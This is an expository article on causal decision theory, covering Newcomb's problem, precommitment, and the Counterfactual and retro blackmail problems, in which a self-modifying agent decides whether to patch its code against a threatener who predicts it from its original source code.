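# Threats based on a forecast of how a causal decision theory agent will rewrite itself

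## What are a causal agent, a rewrite and a predicted threat?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the option whose causal effects are best in expectation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes it as probably the most popular version of the view that rational agents maximise expected utility. Philosophers developed CDT mainly with human choosers in mind, but a computer program could follow it too. A program may also be able to change its own decision procedure, which people mostly can't do. Such a change is called a rewrite, or self-modification.

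Rewrites matter most when someone else is predicting the agent. A threatener is a party that will harm the agent unless the agent pays, even though carrying out the threat also hurts the threatener. If the threatener only threatens agents it expects to pay, a CDT agent has a good reason to rewrite itself to refuse before the threatener makes its prediction. But a clever threatener may correctly forecast the rewrite before the agent makes it. It is not obvious what a CDT agent should do in that case.

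### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

The expected utility of an option is a weighted average. The agent lists the states the world might be in, works out how much it would value the result of the option in each one, and weights each value by the probability of that state if it takes the option. For an option A and states S₁, S₂ and so on:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ if A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), differ mostly over what "if" means in "how likely the state is if the agent takes A". In EDT, it means ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the state is given the news that the agent takes A. In CDT, only the influence that taking A would have on the state matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as a contrast between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious acts,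 which help to produce one. The same act is usually both auspicious and efficacious.

They recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

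| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes. It assigns some probability q to the million being there, and its choice can't change q because the predictor has already finished its work. Taking one box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

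An EDT agent takes one box because its choice is evidence about what the predictor expected. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates the expected values for an agent who is 95 per cent confident in the prediction. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

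One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, so the agent already knows her advice and may as well follow it. They compare one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers but didn't get rich by buying their tickets. Neal (2026) reports in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. Neal sides with the two-boxers whenever the predictor works by ordinary statistical means, and describes versions of the problem that someone could stage with present-day methods.

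### What the agent holds fixed

Newcomb's problem is relevant to threats because it shows what a CDT agent treats as settled. To evaluate an option, the agent imagines choosing it, recomputes the effects of that choice, and leaves everything the choice does not cause as it was. This imagined situation is called a causal counterfactual.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates two kinds of supposition with the example of Germany having nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone asking what would have happened if Germany had built them keeps the history up to that point, including Hitler's character, changes that one fact and works out what would follow. The likely result is that Hitler uses them. Someone who instead learned that Germany really did have the weapons would infer that something, perhaps sabotage, had prevented their use, because they know Germany never dropped a nuclear bomb.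 CDT uses the first kind of supposition and EDT the second.

So a CDT agent in front of the boxes imagines taking one, then imagines taking both, and holds the contents fixed each time. Whichever way it chooses, the predictor is wrong in one of the two imagined situations. The agent can be nearly certain that the predictor has foreseen its choice and still not count this as a reason to choose either way, because the prediction is not causally downstream of the choice (the choice doesn't affect it, directly or through intermediate steps).

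### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how this habit can be exploited in a problem they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for honesty and for skill at predicting how AI systems behave in simple thought experiments, gets the agent's source code and is then, by stipulation, a perfect predictor.

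The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for 24 hours and then activates, and the only way to stop it is for the agent to transfer $100 million to the researcher in that time. The researcher would send the agent the demand, with proof that the virus is live, upon deploying it. But the researcher is very risk averse and will deploy the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

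| | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| No virus | $0 | $0 |
| Virus deployed, agent pays | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Virus deployed, agent refuses | −$150 million or worse | −$150 million or worse |

When a victim refuses to pay an ordinary blackmailer, the blackmailer has to decide whether to carry out the threat. Doing so would leave the blackmailer worse off, so the victim may reasonably doubt that it will happen. The virus removes that doubt because the researcher can't change their mind after deploying it. Deploying it is the researcher's commitment, the binding decision to carry out the threat if the agent doesn't pay.

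Suppose the message arrives and the agent follows CDT. The virus is already live, and refusing to pay won't recall it. The agent pays because it loses $100 million in the causal counterfactual where it pays and $150 million or more in the one where it refuses. The researcher released the virus because they had read the agent's code and knew it would pay. The agent would not have received the message if it were the kind of agent that refuses.

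An agent using EDT would also pay once it has received the message, because it too takes the live virus as given and would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein attribute the problem to a procedure the two theories share, in which the agent first updates on what it has observed and then picks the best remaining action.

Before the researcher has its code, the same CDT agent would benefit from making itself unable to pay, if it could. The researcher would then read the code of an agent that refuses, and would not release the virus. The agent's change to itself causally affects what the researcher reads, so the agent counts this benefit when it decides. Soares and Fallenstein note that a CDT agent whose code is about to be stolen would even pay for the chance to commit itself to refusing. If it is otherwise sure of being blackmailed, it should be willing to pay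 up to $100 million.

The commitment does carry a risk. Let d be the agent's probability that the virus goes live if it stays as it is, and e the probability if it commits itself to refusing. If the damage is exactly $150 million, the agent expects to lose $100d million by staying as it is and $150e million by committing, so committing reduces its expected loss only when e is less than two-thirds of d. If the researcher reads the commitment, e falls to roughly zero. If the commitment has no effect on the researcher, e equals d, and the commitment only adds $50 million to the agent's loss whenever the virus goes live.

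### Binding and rewriting

Decision theorists call this kind of commitment precommitment or binding. The usual reference is Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, which uses "binding" to mean irrevocably fixing now what one will do later. Its cases involve infinities. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, and she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, so if none of her choices influences the later ones, she takes them all and is expelled. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a million pieces, she could eat those and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, conclude that rational agents should welcome the power to bind themselves, and that an agent without it is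 unlucky rather than irrational.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes binding from willpower. An agent with great willpower sticks to the plan it makes, while an agent that can bind itself has an additional option at the start that leads directly to the result the plan would have produced. A CDT agent that merely resolves to refuse blackmail still has to decide whether to pay when the message arrives, and as long as it follows CDT, it will decide to pay. Binding removes that decision. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes it as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deliberating.

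A program that can edit itself can do this literally. The patch is the rewrite in which it installs code that refuses, in place of code that would have compared a loss of 100 with a loss of 150. An agent could also replace its entire decision procedure. People call whatever a CDT agent would choose to become "Son-of-CDT".

An agent following CDT can want to stop following it because its actions can influence the prediction only before the predictor examines it. Afterwards, it can choose only which boxes to take or whether to pay. The agent wants the same money throughout, unlike Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast because he expects the Sirens to distort what he wants. Soares and Fallenstein conclude more generally that an agent about to enter a situation in which CDT does badly will, by CDT's own standard, do best to rewrite itself beforehand.

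Hardly anyone disputes that an agent able to commit itself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. Schwarz calls this uncontroversial, though he doesn't think an agent can rationally decide to one-box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance even though one-boxing itself is irrational. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the term *ex ante* optimal policy for what an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier point, which in Newcomb's problem is to one-box.

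*Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess, 2012) compares the situation to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a large prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. The prize depends only on the intention, so by tomorrow there is no reason left to drink. Burgess argues that one can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

A rewrite is worth making in Newcomb's problem only if it influences the prediction enough, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives the threshold. Its causal diagram has an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory but none from the agent's act. The arrow represents whatever the predictor can detect about how the agent decides, for example from its body language or neural activity. Let Δ be the amount by which switching from a two-boxing theory to a one-boxing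 theory raises the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. The switch costs the small sum x for certain and has an expected gain of Δ times the large sum z, so it pays when Δ is greater than x/z. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, Δ must exceed 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. Sjölander asks which theory a policy-maker should promote across a whole population, but the same calculation applies to a single agent considering a rewrite.

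Whether a causal agent should rewrite itself depends on which predictors it expects to meet. Schwarz imagines a demon who puts the million in the opaque box only for agents that would take both boxes in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both of this demon's boxes, but an agent that had rewritten itself to take one box in the original problem gets $1,000, while one that would still take both gets $1,001,000. An agent that knows nothing about the predictors it will meet therefore has no clear reason to rewrite itself. The decision is easier with blackmail if the agent knows what sort of threatener to expect.

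The more serious limit is timing. Meacham considers a predictor who made the prediction before the agent was born. A CDT agent then gains nothing by binding itself to one-box, however early in life, because nothing it does can affect the prediction. It takes both boxes and gets the thousand.

A threatener can get the same head start by copying the agent's original code before any rewrite and using it to predict what the agent will turn itself into and whether a threat will pay. The agent still has time to install the patch before the threatener commits, which is roughly how Soares and Fallenstein set up what they call the retro blackmail problem. Because the copy has already been made, a CDT agent will tend to treat the forecast like the contents of Newcomb's boxes and conclude that patching itself leaves e equal to d. But the threatener is forecasting this very decision, so an accurate one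 will have foreseen whether the agent installs the patch, and will leave the agent alone if it does.

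## What happens when the threatener holds only the agent's original code?

Soares and Fallenstein devised retro blackmail to show why programmers shouldn't rely on an agent that can rewrite itself to repair a faulty decision procedure. A CDT agent has reason to make such repairs and would fix some of CDT's faults, but others don't count as faults by CDT's own standard, so the agent would leave them alone.

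The paper first presents a simpler problem based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent knows that someone is about to copy it and that it will then play against the copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, it turns itself into an agent that cooperates, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it declines to make this change, because its choice can no longer affect whether the copy cooperates, and defecting earns it 1 more in either case. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1.

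The agent wants the same thing before and after its original code is copied, but afterward it no longer thinks rewriting itself would help. In retro blackmail, a blackmailer has the copy.

### The order of events

The virus and the sums of money are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher now works from an old version of the agent:

1. The researcher obtains the agent's original code.
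2. The agent, which knows the whole situation, gets a chance to rewrite itself. It can install the patch or stay as it is.
3. The researcher decides whether to deploy the virus. They know that the agent had the chance to rewrite itself, but they have only the original code to tell them whether it took it.
4. If the virus is live, the agent pays or refuses. A patched agent refuses. An agent that still follows CDT pays.

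The researcher therefore has to forecast two decisions. The later one is easy, since anyone who knows that an agent follows CDT can tell that it will pay once the virus is live. It is harder to forecast whether the agent will install the patch when it has the chance. The researcher could run the original code in a simulation of the whole sequence, or recognise the code as CDT and do the agent's calculation themselves. As before, they deploy the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

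| | Virus goes live | No virus |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch and would refuse | Agent −$150 million, researcher −$150 million | $0 each |
| Agent stays as it is and would pay | Agent −$100 million, researcher +$100 million | $0 each |

If the forecast is accurate, only two of these four results can happen. The researcher won't release the virus against an agent that has patched itself, and will release it against one that hasn't. So the agent either installs the patch and loses nothing, or stays as it is and loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein take it as clear that the agent would do better to install the patch.

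### What the patch seems to cost

A CDT agent doesn't make that comparison. Installing the patch changes the program that the agent will run from now on, but it doesn't change the copy in the researcher's hands, and the forecast depends on the copy. The agent therefore assigns the same probability p to the virus going live whichever option it is considering. In millions of dollars:

Expected loss with the patch = 150p

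Expected loss without the patch = 100p

Extra expected loss from the patch = 50p

If p is 0.2, for example, the agent expects to lose $30 million with the patch and $20 million without it. The patch looks worse whenever p is above zero, and the gap is largest when the agent is most confident that the threat is coming.

The agent would even pay up to $50p million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein say in a footnote that p is the probability the agent assigns to its simulated copy avoiding the patch, and that p could consistently be 1. In that case, the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the patch, just under the $50 million at which it would be indifferent. It would then also pay the researcher $100 million, losing $149 million in total, and would consider itself $1 million better off than if it had accepted the patch.

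According to the footnote, a probability of 1 depends on how one constructs the causal graph, and Sjölander's framework helps explain why. In that framework, each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. To work out a causal counterfactual, one replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value. In the natural graph of retro blackmail, the original code causes both the forecast and the agent's decision about the patch, but neither of these causes the other. The agent can study its original code, conclude that the copy will avoid the patch, and set p to 1. When it then imagines installing the patch itself, it replaces only the equation for its own decision, and p stays at 1 because the forecast isn't downstream of that decision.

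Sjölander also describes consistency, the property that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else unchanged. A CDT agent with a correct model is therefore right about the option it takes. Here it expects to lose $100 million by staying as it is, and it does. The other figure, a $150 million loss with the patch, is for a situation that an accurate researcher would never bring about.

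That situation could still arise if the researcher couldn't predict the patch from the agent's original code. Suppose the agent's programmers install the patch overnight on a whim. The researcher releases the virus, expecting the agent to pay, but the patched agent refuses and loses the full $150 million. The agent would have been sensible to pay the programmers $49 million not to install the patch. CDT treats a patch that the agent chooses for itself in the same way, even though the researcher has forecast that choice.

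### Why an earlier offer makes no difference

According to Soares and Fallenstein, the agent would have refused the patch even if the offer had come before the researcher got the code. The researcher reasons from the original code, which is the program as it stood before any patch. For example, the agent's developers might keep an archive of the first version, which the researcher will break into next week. A patch installed today changes the running program but not the archive, so the researcher will read the same code whatever the agent does. This means p is the same for both options, and the patch still seems to leave the agent 50p worse off.

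An early patch works in Counterfactual Blackmail only because the researcher there gets the code that the agent is running at the time.

The agent in retro blackmail would take a precaution that causally prevented the blackmail. If it could delete the archive before the break-in, the researcher would have nothing to base a forecast on, and a risk-averse researcher wouldn't deploy the virus. Deleting the archive would save the agent an expected $100p million, where p is its probability of being blackmailed, so an agent sure of being blackmailed would pay up to $100 million to do it. The same agent would pay $49 million to avoid the patch, even though the patch would protect it just as well if the researcher had forecast it.

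According to Soares and Fallenstein, the agent's behaviour has no effect on the copy's behaviour in any causal counterfactual constructed at or after the agent's inception. The programmers who write the first version can affect the copy, because they write the original code. If they include a rule against paying blackmailers, the researcher will read it. Under CDT, the programmers should therefore include the rule, but the finished agent should not add it if they left it out.

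### Two self-consistent outcomes

The calculation so far takes p as given, but p isn't independent of what the agent expects itself to do. It is the probability that the researcher will forecast an agent that pays, and the researcher is forecasting this very decision. Suppose that the researcher is always right, that they deploy the virus exactly when they forecast an unpatched agent, and that the agent knows all this. Its probability for the virus should then equal its probability that it will stay as it is. There are three cases to check:

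- **p is 1.** The patch seems to cost $50 million, so the agent stays as it is. The researcher has foreseen this and deploys the virus. The agent's belief was correct.
- **p is between 0 and 1.** The patch still seems to cost something, so the agent will certainly stay as it is. But then p should have been 1, so this belief can't survive the agent's noticing what it is about to do.
- **p is exactly 0.** The agent expects to lose nothing either way and is indifferent. If it stays as it is, the researcher will have foreseen that, and p should have been 1. If it installs the patch, the researcher will have foreseen a refusal and will leave it alone. The agent's belief was correct in this second case.

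Two outcomes are consistent with an accurate forecast and with CDT. Either the agent has no patch, receives the threat and pays $100 million, or it has the patch, receives no threat and loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein write that the agent would never modify itself to fix the vulnerability, which is slightly too strong. In their own reconstruction of its reasoning, the agent's choice doesn't matter if the copy commits itself to refusing, so in that case the agent is free to install the patch.

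The good outcome is fragile because it requires the agent to be certain that the researcher will leave it alone. Suppose it starts out only 99 per cent sure, so that p is 0.01. It expects to lose $1.5 million with the patch and $1 million without it, so it decides against the patch. It then realises that the researcher will have foreseen this decision. Its p rises to 1, and the patch now seems to add $50 million to its expected loss instead of $500,000. The agent still goes without the patch and loses $100 million, having first rejected it to avoid an expected cost of $500,000.

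An imperfect forecast has the same effect. Suppose the researcher is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever way the agent decides. An agent planning to install the patch should then think there is a 1 per cent chance that the researcher wrongly predicts its choice and releases the virus anyway. That chance makes staying unpatched look $500,000 better, so the agent has reason to abandon its plan. The only stable outcome left is the one in which the agent does without the patch and expects to pay 99 times out of 100. Agents that do this lose $99 million each on average, while agents that installed the patch would lose $1.5 million each.

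If installing the patch costs anything, the result is the same even when the agent has no doubt. Suppose the rewrite uses a dollar's worth of computing time. An agent whose p is exactly 0 would rather save the dollar, and the researcher foresees that too.

Game theorists have a standard test for equilibria that depend on this kind of certainty. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which studies causal diagrams with several decision-makers, describes a version called trembling-hand perfection. The test alters the game so that every player has a small probability of making each available move by mistake. An equilibrium of the original game passes if it is the limit of equilibria of the altered games as those probabilities shrink towards zero. With two players, the test rules out every weakly dominated policy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does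 worse.

Installing the patch is weakly dominated in the payoff table above. It costs the agent $50 million more than staying as it is if the virus goes live, and makes no difference if there is no virus. The outcome in which the agent installs the patch and the researcher holds off is an equilibrium, since neither would gain by changing only their own move, but it fails the test. The outcome in which the agent pays does pass. This is only weak support for the claim that the agent ought to stay as it is, because the test assumes that the researcher moves independently of the agent, and a researcher who forecasts the agent's move does not. But the CDT agent makes the same assumption, so the test does describe where its reasoning will lead.

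The blog post *Newcomblike problems are the norm* describes an everyday case with the same structure. A job candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000, whether they then act boldly or timidly. A candidate who comes across as shy gets nothing if they act timidly, and gets laughed at if they act boldly, which is worth −$10. People who know they are going to act timidly come across as shy. Once the interview is under way, acting timidly can't hurt and might save $10, so a candidate who follows CDT acts timidly and loses the job. According to the post, a CDT agent that knew about the interview in advance would commit itself to acting boldly, because it could still influence how it came across. The agent has no such remedy in retro blackmail, because its original code could be influenced only before the agent existed.

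Small incentives can also work in the other direction. Suppose the patch brings some unrelated benefit worth $1 million. The agent will now install it whenever 50p is less than 1, that is, when p is below 0.02. The good outcome can then occur even if the agent is slightly unsure, as it would be with a researcher who is 99 per cent accurate. But the bad outcome also remains possible, because an agent that is sure the virus is coming still expects the patch to cost it $50 million and bring a benefit of only $1 million. Which outcome occurs depends on what the agent believes when it starts deliberating, and the researcher would have to work that out from the code too.

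The benefit of installing the patch has to be more than $50 million to eliminate the bad outcome altogether. If someone offered the agent $51 million to install it, the agent would accept even if it were certain of being blackmailed. A researcher who knew about the offer would forecast the patch and not blackmail the agent, so the agent would keep the $51 million and avoid losing $100 million.

### Two ways of reasoning about the copy

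Soares and Fallenstein present the reasoning for and against the patch as two monologues. Both speakers agree that nobody is blackmailing the agent yet, that somebody may later, and that the agent could commit now to refusing all such demands. They also agree that the blackmailers will decide what to do by looking at how an instance of the agent, run from its original code, would behave.

The first speaker, an agent that started out with CDT, treats the instance as a separate party that it doesn't control. If the instance commits itself to refusing, the blackmailers will stay away, and nothing the speaker does now will matter. If the instance doesn't, the blackmailers will come whatever the speaker does now, and the speaker will be better off if it can still pay. So the speaker decides not to commit itself.

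The second speaker observes that the instance is running the same code and considering the same question, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the speaker commits itself to refusing, the instance will too, and the blackmailers will stay away. Otherwise, neither will commit and the blackmailers will come, so the speaker commits itself.

The first speaker is right about both of its cases. If the instance stayed as it was, an agent that had committed itself would lose $150 million and one that hadn't would lose $100 million. The speakers disagree about which outcomes to compare. The first holds the researcher's decision fixed and compares the two entries in each column of the payoff table. The second compares only the two entries that are possible if the forecast is accurate, which are a patch with no virus, and a live virus with no patch.

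*Newcomblike problems are the norm* illustrates the first pattern of reasoning with a game in which two identical agents each decide whether to give away a token or keep it. The CDT agent reasons that it does better to keep its token whether agents spawned from its template give theirs away or keep them. The post objects that the agent can't choose separately from those agents, because it is one of them. A defender of CDT can accept that the choices will match and still deny that either one causes the other. Turning the second speaker's argument into a decision theory requires a rule for what else changes when an algorithm gives a different output (a logical counterfactual), and Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory one when they wrote.

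The second speaker's argument doesn't require the instance to match the agent perfectly. The agent may have learned something since the researcher took the code, it may use random numbers, or the researcher may imitate its surroundings imperfectly. Let m be the probability that the forecast matches what the agent does, whichever option it takes. An agent that installs the patch loses $150 million × (1 − m) on average, and one that doesn't loses $100 million × m, so the patch is better when m is above 0.6. If the forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, the average losses are $15 million with the patch and $90 million without it. The first speaker turns the patch down at every level of accuracy, unless it is certain that the virus isn't coming.

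## Do causal counterfactuals hold the threatener's commitment fixed?

Causal counterfactuals hold the threatener's commitment fixed if the agent treats the rewrite as its choice, because the rewrite doesn't affect the forecast behind the commitment. The main formulations of CDT agree. Someone can get a different answer by letting something other than the rewrite vary, such as the agent's general disposition, or by denying that the agent's choice is independent of the code that produces it.

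### The causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The graph of retro blackmail starts with the familiar arrows from the original code to the forecast and to the rewrite. It also needs nodes for the commitment, the response and the agent's loss, with these arrows:

- The forecast affects the commitment.
- The rewrite affects the response, and so does the commitment, because the agent has nothing to pay for unless the virus is live.
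- The commitment and the response together settle how much the agent loses.

The rewrite and the commitment are correlated because both result from the original code, but the rewrite does not cause the commitment, directly or indirectly.

Drawing an arrow from the response to the forecast, on the grounds that the researcher is trying to predict the response, would create a loop, because the forecast affects the commitment and the commitment affects the response. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids such loops by treating an accurate prediction as dependent on the agent's decision rule rather than on the decision itself. This treatment fits a researcher who works from the agent's code.

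### Intervening on the rewrite

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard method for getting a causal counterfactual out of a graph, which he calls an intervention. For the rewrite, it goes like this:

1. Find the node that represents the choice, which is the rewrite.
2. Cut every arrow leading into it. There is only one, from the original code.
3. Set the node to "patch".
4. Recompute whatever is downstream. This changes the response and the loss. The forecast and the commitment aren't downstream, so they keep the probabilities they had.
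5. Put the arrow back and do the same for "no patch".

The second step distinguishes an intervention from an observation. If the arrow were still there, learning that the agent had installed the patch would give us evidence about its original code, and so about the forecast, but removing the arrow blocks that inference.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, writes the causal expected utility of an act a as:

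EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(act = a)) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, Cr is the agent's credence (its degree of belief), and "do" means that an intervention has set the act to a. To find the credences after an intervention, let x be the value the agent chooses, z the values of everything that isn't downstream of the choice, and y the values of everything that is:

Cr(x, y, z | do(x)) = Cr(x and y and z) / Cr(x given z)

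Dividing by Cr(x given z) removes the agent's estimate of how likely it was to choose x given the background z, which is the information the cut arrow represented.

For example, suppose an agent hasn't yet worked out what its code will do. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will install the patch, and that the researcher's forecast is right 90 per cent of the time either way. It then has these credences:

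| | Virus goes live | No virus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Agent stays as it is | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

If the agent learned that it was going to install the patch, its credence in the virus would fall to 0.03/0.30, or 10 per cent. If it intervenes to install the patch, the formula gives 0.03 divided by (0.03/0.66), which is 0.66. The result is also 0.66 if it intervenes to stay unchanged. The agent therefore expects to lose $99 million with the patch and $66 million without it. Ordinary conditional probabilities again give $15 million with the patch and $90 million without it.

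An experiment could in principle measure the probabilities that CDT uses. MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns acts at random to similar agents, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. Suppose 200 agents have the same original code and would all stay unpatched if left alone. After the researcher has copied the code, an experimenter tosses a coin for each agent without the researcher's knowledge and patches those that get heads. The researcher expects all 200 to pay and releases a virus against each. The patch then costs each patched agent $50 million, as it did when the programmers installed it on a whim, but none of the agents chose it.

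### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Philosophers had formulated CDT before Pearl's method was available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces one version to a letter that Robert Stalnaker sent David Lewis in 1972, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and made public in 1978. It replaces conditional probabilities with the probabilities of counterfactual statements:

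EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

Here "A > S" means "if the agent were to do A, S would be the case". The relevant statements in retro blackmail are "if the agent were to install the patch, the virus would go live" and "if the agent were to stay as it is, the virus would go live". Because the patch has no effect on the researcher, both are true exactly when the virus is going to go live anyway. Each therefore has probability p, the agent's overall probability that the virus goes live. The expected losses are $150p million with the patch and $100p million without it, the same as with Pearl's method.

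Lewis's own version, from 1981, uses dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now. The agent weights each hypothesis K by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

The two relevant hypotheses are that the virus will go live whatever the agent does about the patch (probability p) and that there will be no virus either way (probability 1 − p). The expected losses are therefore the same again.

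Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reproduces Lewis's proof that an agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true, so installing the patch would not change it. Suppose an agent could have such influence. That influence would be one of the ways in which things depend on its acts, so a complete dependency hypothesis would already include it. The complete hypothesis would then hold whatever the agent did, which contradicts the supposition.

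In unusual cases, Gibbard and Harper's formula can fail where Lewis's still applies. If the researcher decides partly by tossing a coin after the rewrite, there may be no fact about whether the virus *would* go live if the agent installed the patch, and so no suitable probability for Gibbard and Harper's formula. Lewis's formula still works because a dependency hypothesis can specify the chance of the virus going live. That chance would be the same with or without the patch, so the agent would still stay as it is.

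### Which event is the agent's choice?

All these calculations treat the rewrite as the choice. Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT doesn't specify how to find the choice in a realistic model of the world. A detailed enough description of a computer would contain transistors but no single item called "the decision". Someone has to draw a boundary around part of the machine and treat what happens inside it as one node. This is harder if the agent is spread over several machines.

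The choice of node matters in retro blackmail. MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised causal graphs can show the alternatives. In these graphs, each ordinary variable has a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, and the agent's policy consists of all its decision rules. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, much as in Sjölander's, the prediction depends on the decision rule, not the decision.

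An agent using ordinary CDT intervenes on the decision D, given what it has observed:

EU(d) = E[U | do(D = d), observations]

A variant called updateless CDT intervenes on the decision rule instead, and leaves out the observations:

EU(r) = E[U | do(rule = r)]

Unlike ordinary CDT, updateless CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because intervening on the rule changes the prediction as well.

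Soares and Fallenstein report that updateless CDT still recommends paying in retro blackmail, even though it evaluates the agent's disposition rather than its act. The reason is easier to see in MacDermott and colleagues' treatment of a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical source code. The code compiles into a separate policy for each player, and physically altering one player's compiled program would leave the other's unchanged. The causal diagram therefore has an arrow from the source code to each policy but none between the policies, so updateless CDT recommends defecting.

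Retro blackmail has the same structure. The agent's current rule and the researcher's forecast both come from the original code, so changing that rule doesn't change what the researcher reads. In Counterfactual Blackmail, where the researcher does read the current program, updateless CDT recommends refusing.

| What the intervention changes | Is the commitment downstream? | Recommendation in retro blackmail |
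|---|---|---|
| The response, once the virus is live | No | Pay |
| The rewrite | No | Stay unpatched |
| The rule that the agent is now running | No | Keep a rule that pays |
| The original code | Yes | Write in a refusal from the start |
| The algorithm's output wherever anyone runs it | Yes | Install the patch |

The last row covers logical decision theories, under which the agent chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere someone runs or predicts it. MacDermott and colleagues classify these theories as using a different notion of causation, so they aren't CDT.

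The case of the original code is less clear. Someone could model retro blackmail like Newcomb's problem, with one node for "the agent's program" that causes both the forecast and the rewrite. The commitment would then be an effect of the program, and updateless CDT would recommend a program that installs the patch. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify what intervening on each variable would involve. Intervening on this node would mean changing the agent and the archived copy together, which the agent can't do by rewriting itself once the copy exists.

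In a second imaginary trial, the coin decides what each agent's original code contains, rather than whether an existing agent gets the patch. The experimenter tosses it before the programmers release each agent, and the agents that get heads have a refusal in their original code. The researcher reads the 200 programs, leaves the 100 refusers alone and blackmails the rest. The refusers lose nothing, and the others lose $100 million each. CDT gives the programmers and the finished agent different advice because it uses the second trial to advise the programmers and the first to advise the agent.

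According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle of maximising utility applies only to options in the agent's direct control, those it could adopt immediately and at will. By this standard, an agent that evaluates alternative versions of its original code isn't applying CDT to its own decision. Barnett is more permissive and defends a policy-based CDT, which treats causal dependence as the right kind of dependence but applies it to policies instead of acts. Barnett recognises that this theory needs an account of what a policy is and where it is located in time. In retro blackmail, the result depends on that location, because the threatener's commitment is causally downstream of a policy located before the copying but not of one located at the time of the rewrite. Either version can fairly be called causal, but the agent can no longer change the earlier policy.

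### Counterfactuals that keep the researcher correct

The threatener's commitment can also vary if we keep the rewrite as the choice but suppose it differently. Stern illustrates the options with the American football coach Pete Carroll, whose team lost the Super Bowl after he called a passing play near the end. Carroll might wonder how the game would have gone if he had called a run. He could form a causal counterfactual and work out the effects of the different call, or he could ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run. Philosophers call the second kind of reasoning backtracking, because it goes from an event back to its causes.

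The patch looks better if counterfactuals backtrack. If the agent were to install it, its original code would have to be code that leads to the patch. The researcher would have seen this in the archive and would not deploy the virus. In 1981, the philosopher Terry Horgan defended taking one box in Newcomb's problem using similar counterfactuals, in which the predictor is correct whichever choice is made.

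If the researcher is always right, Gibbard and Harper's formula now assigns the virus a probability of 0 if the agent installs the patch and 1 if it doesn't, so the patch is the better option. The formula is therefore causal only if we read its counterfactuals without backtracking.

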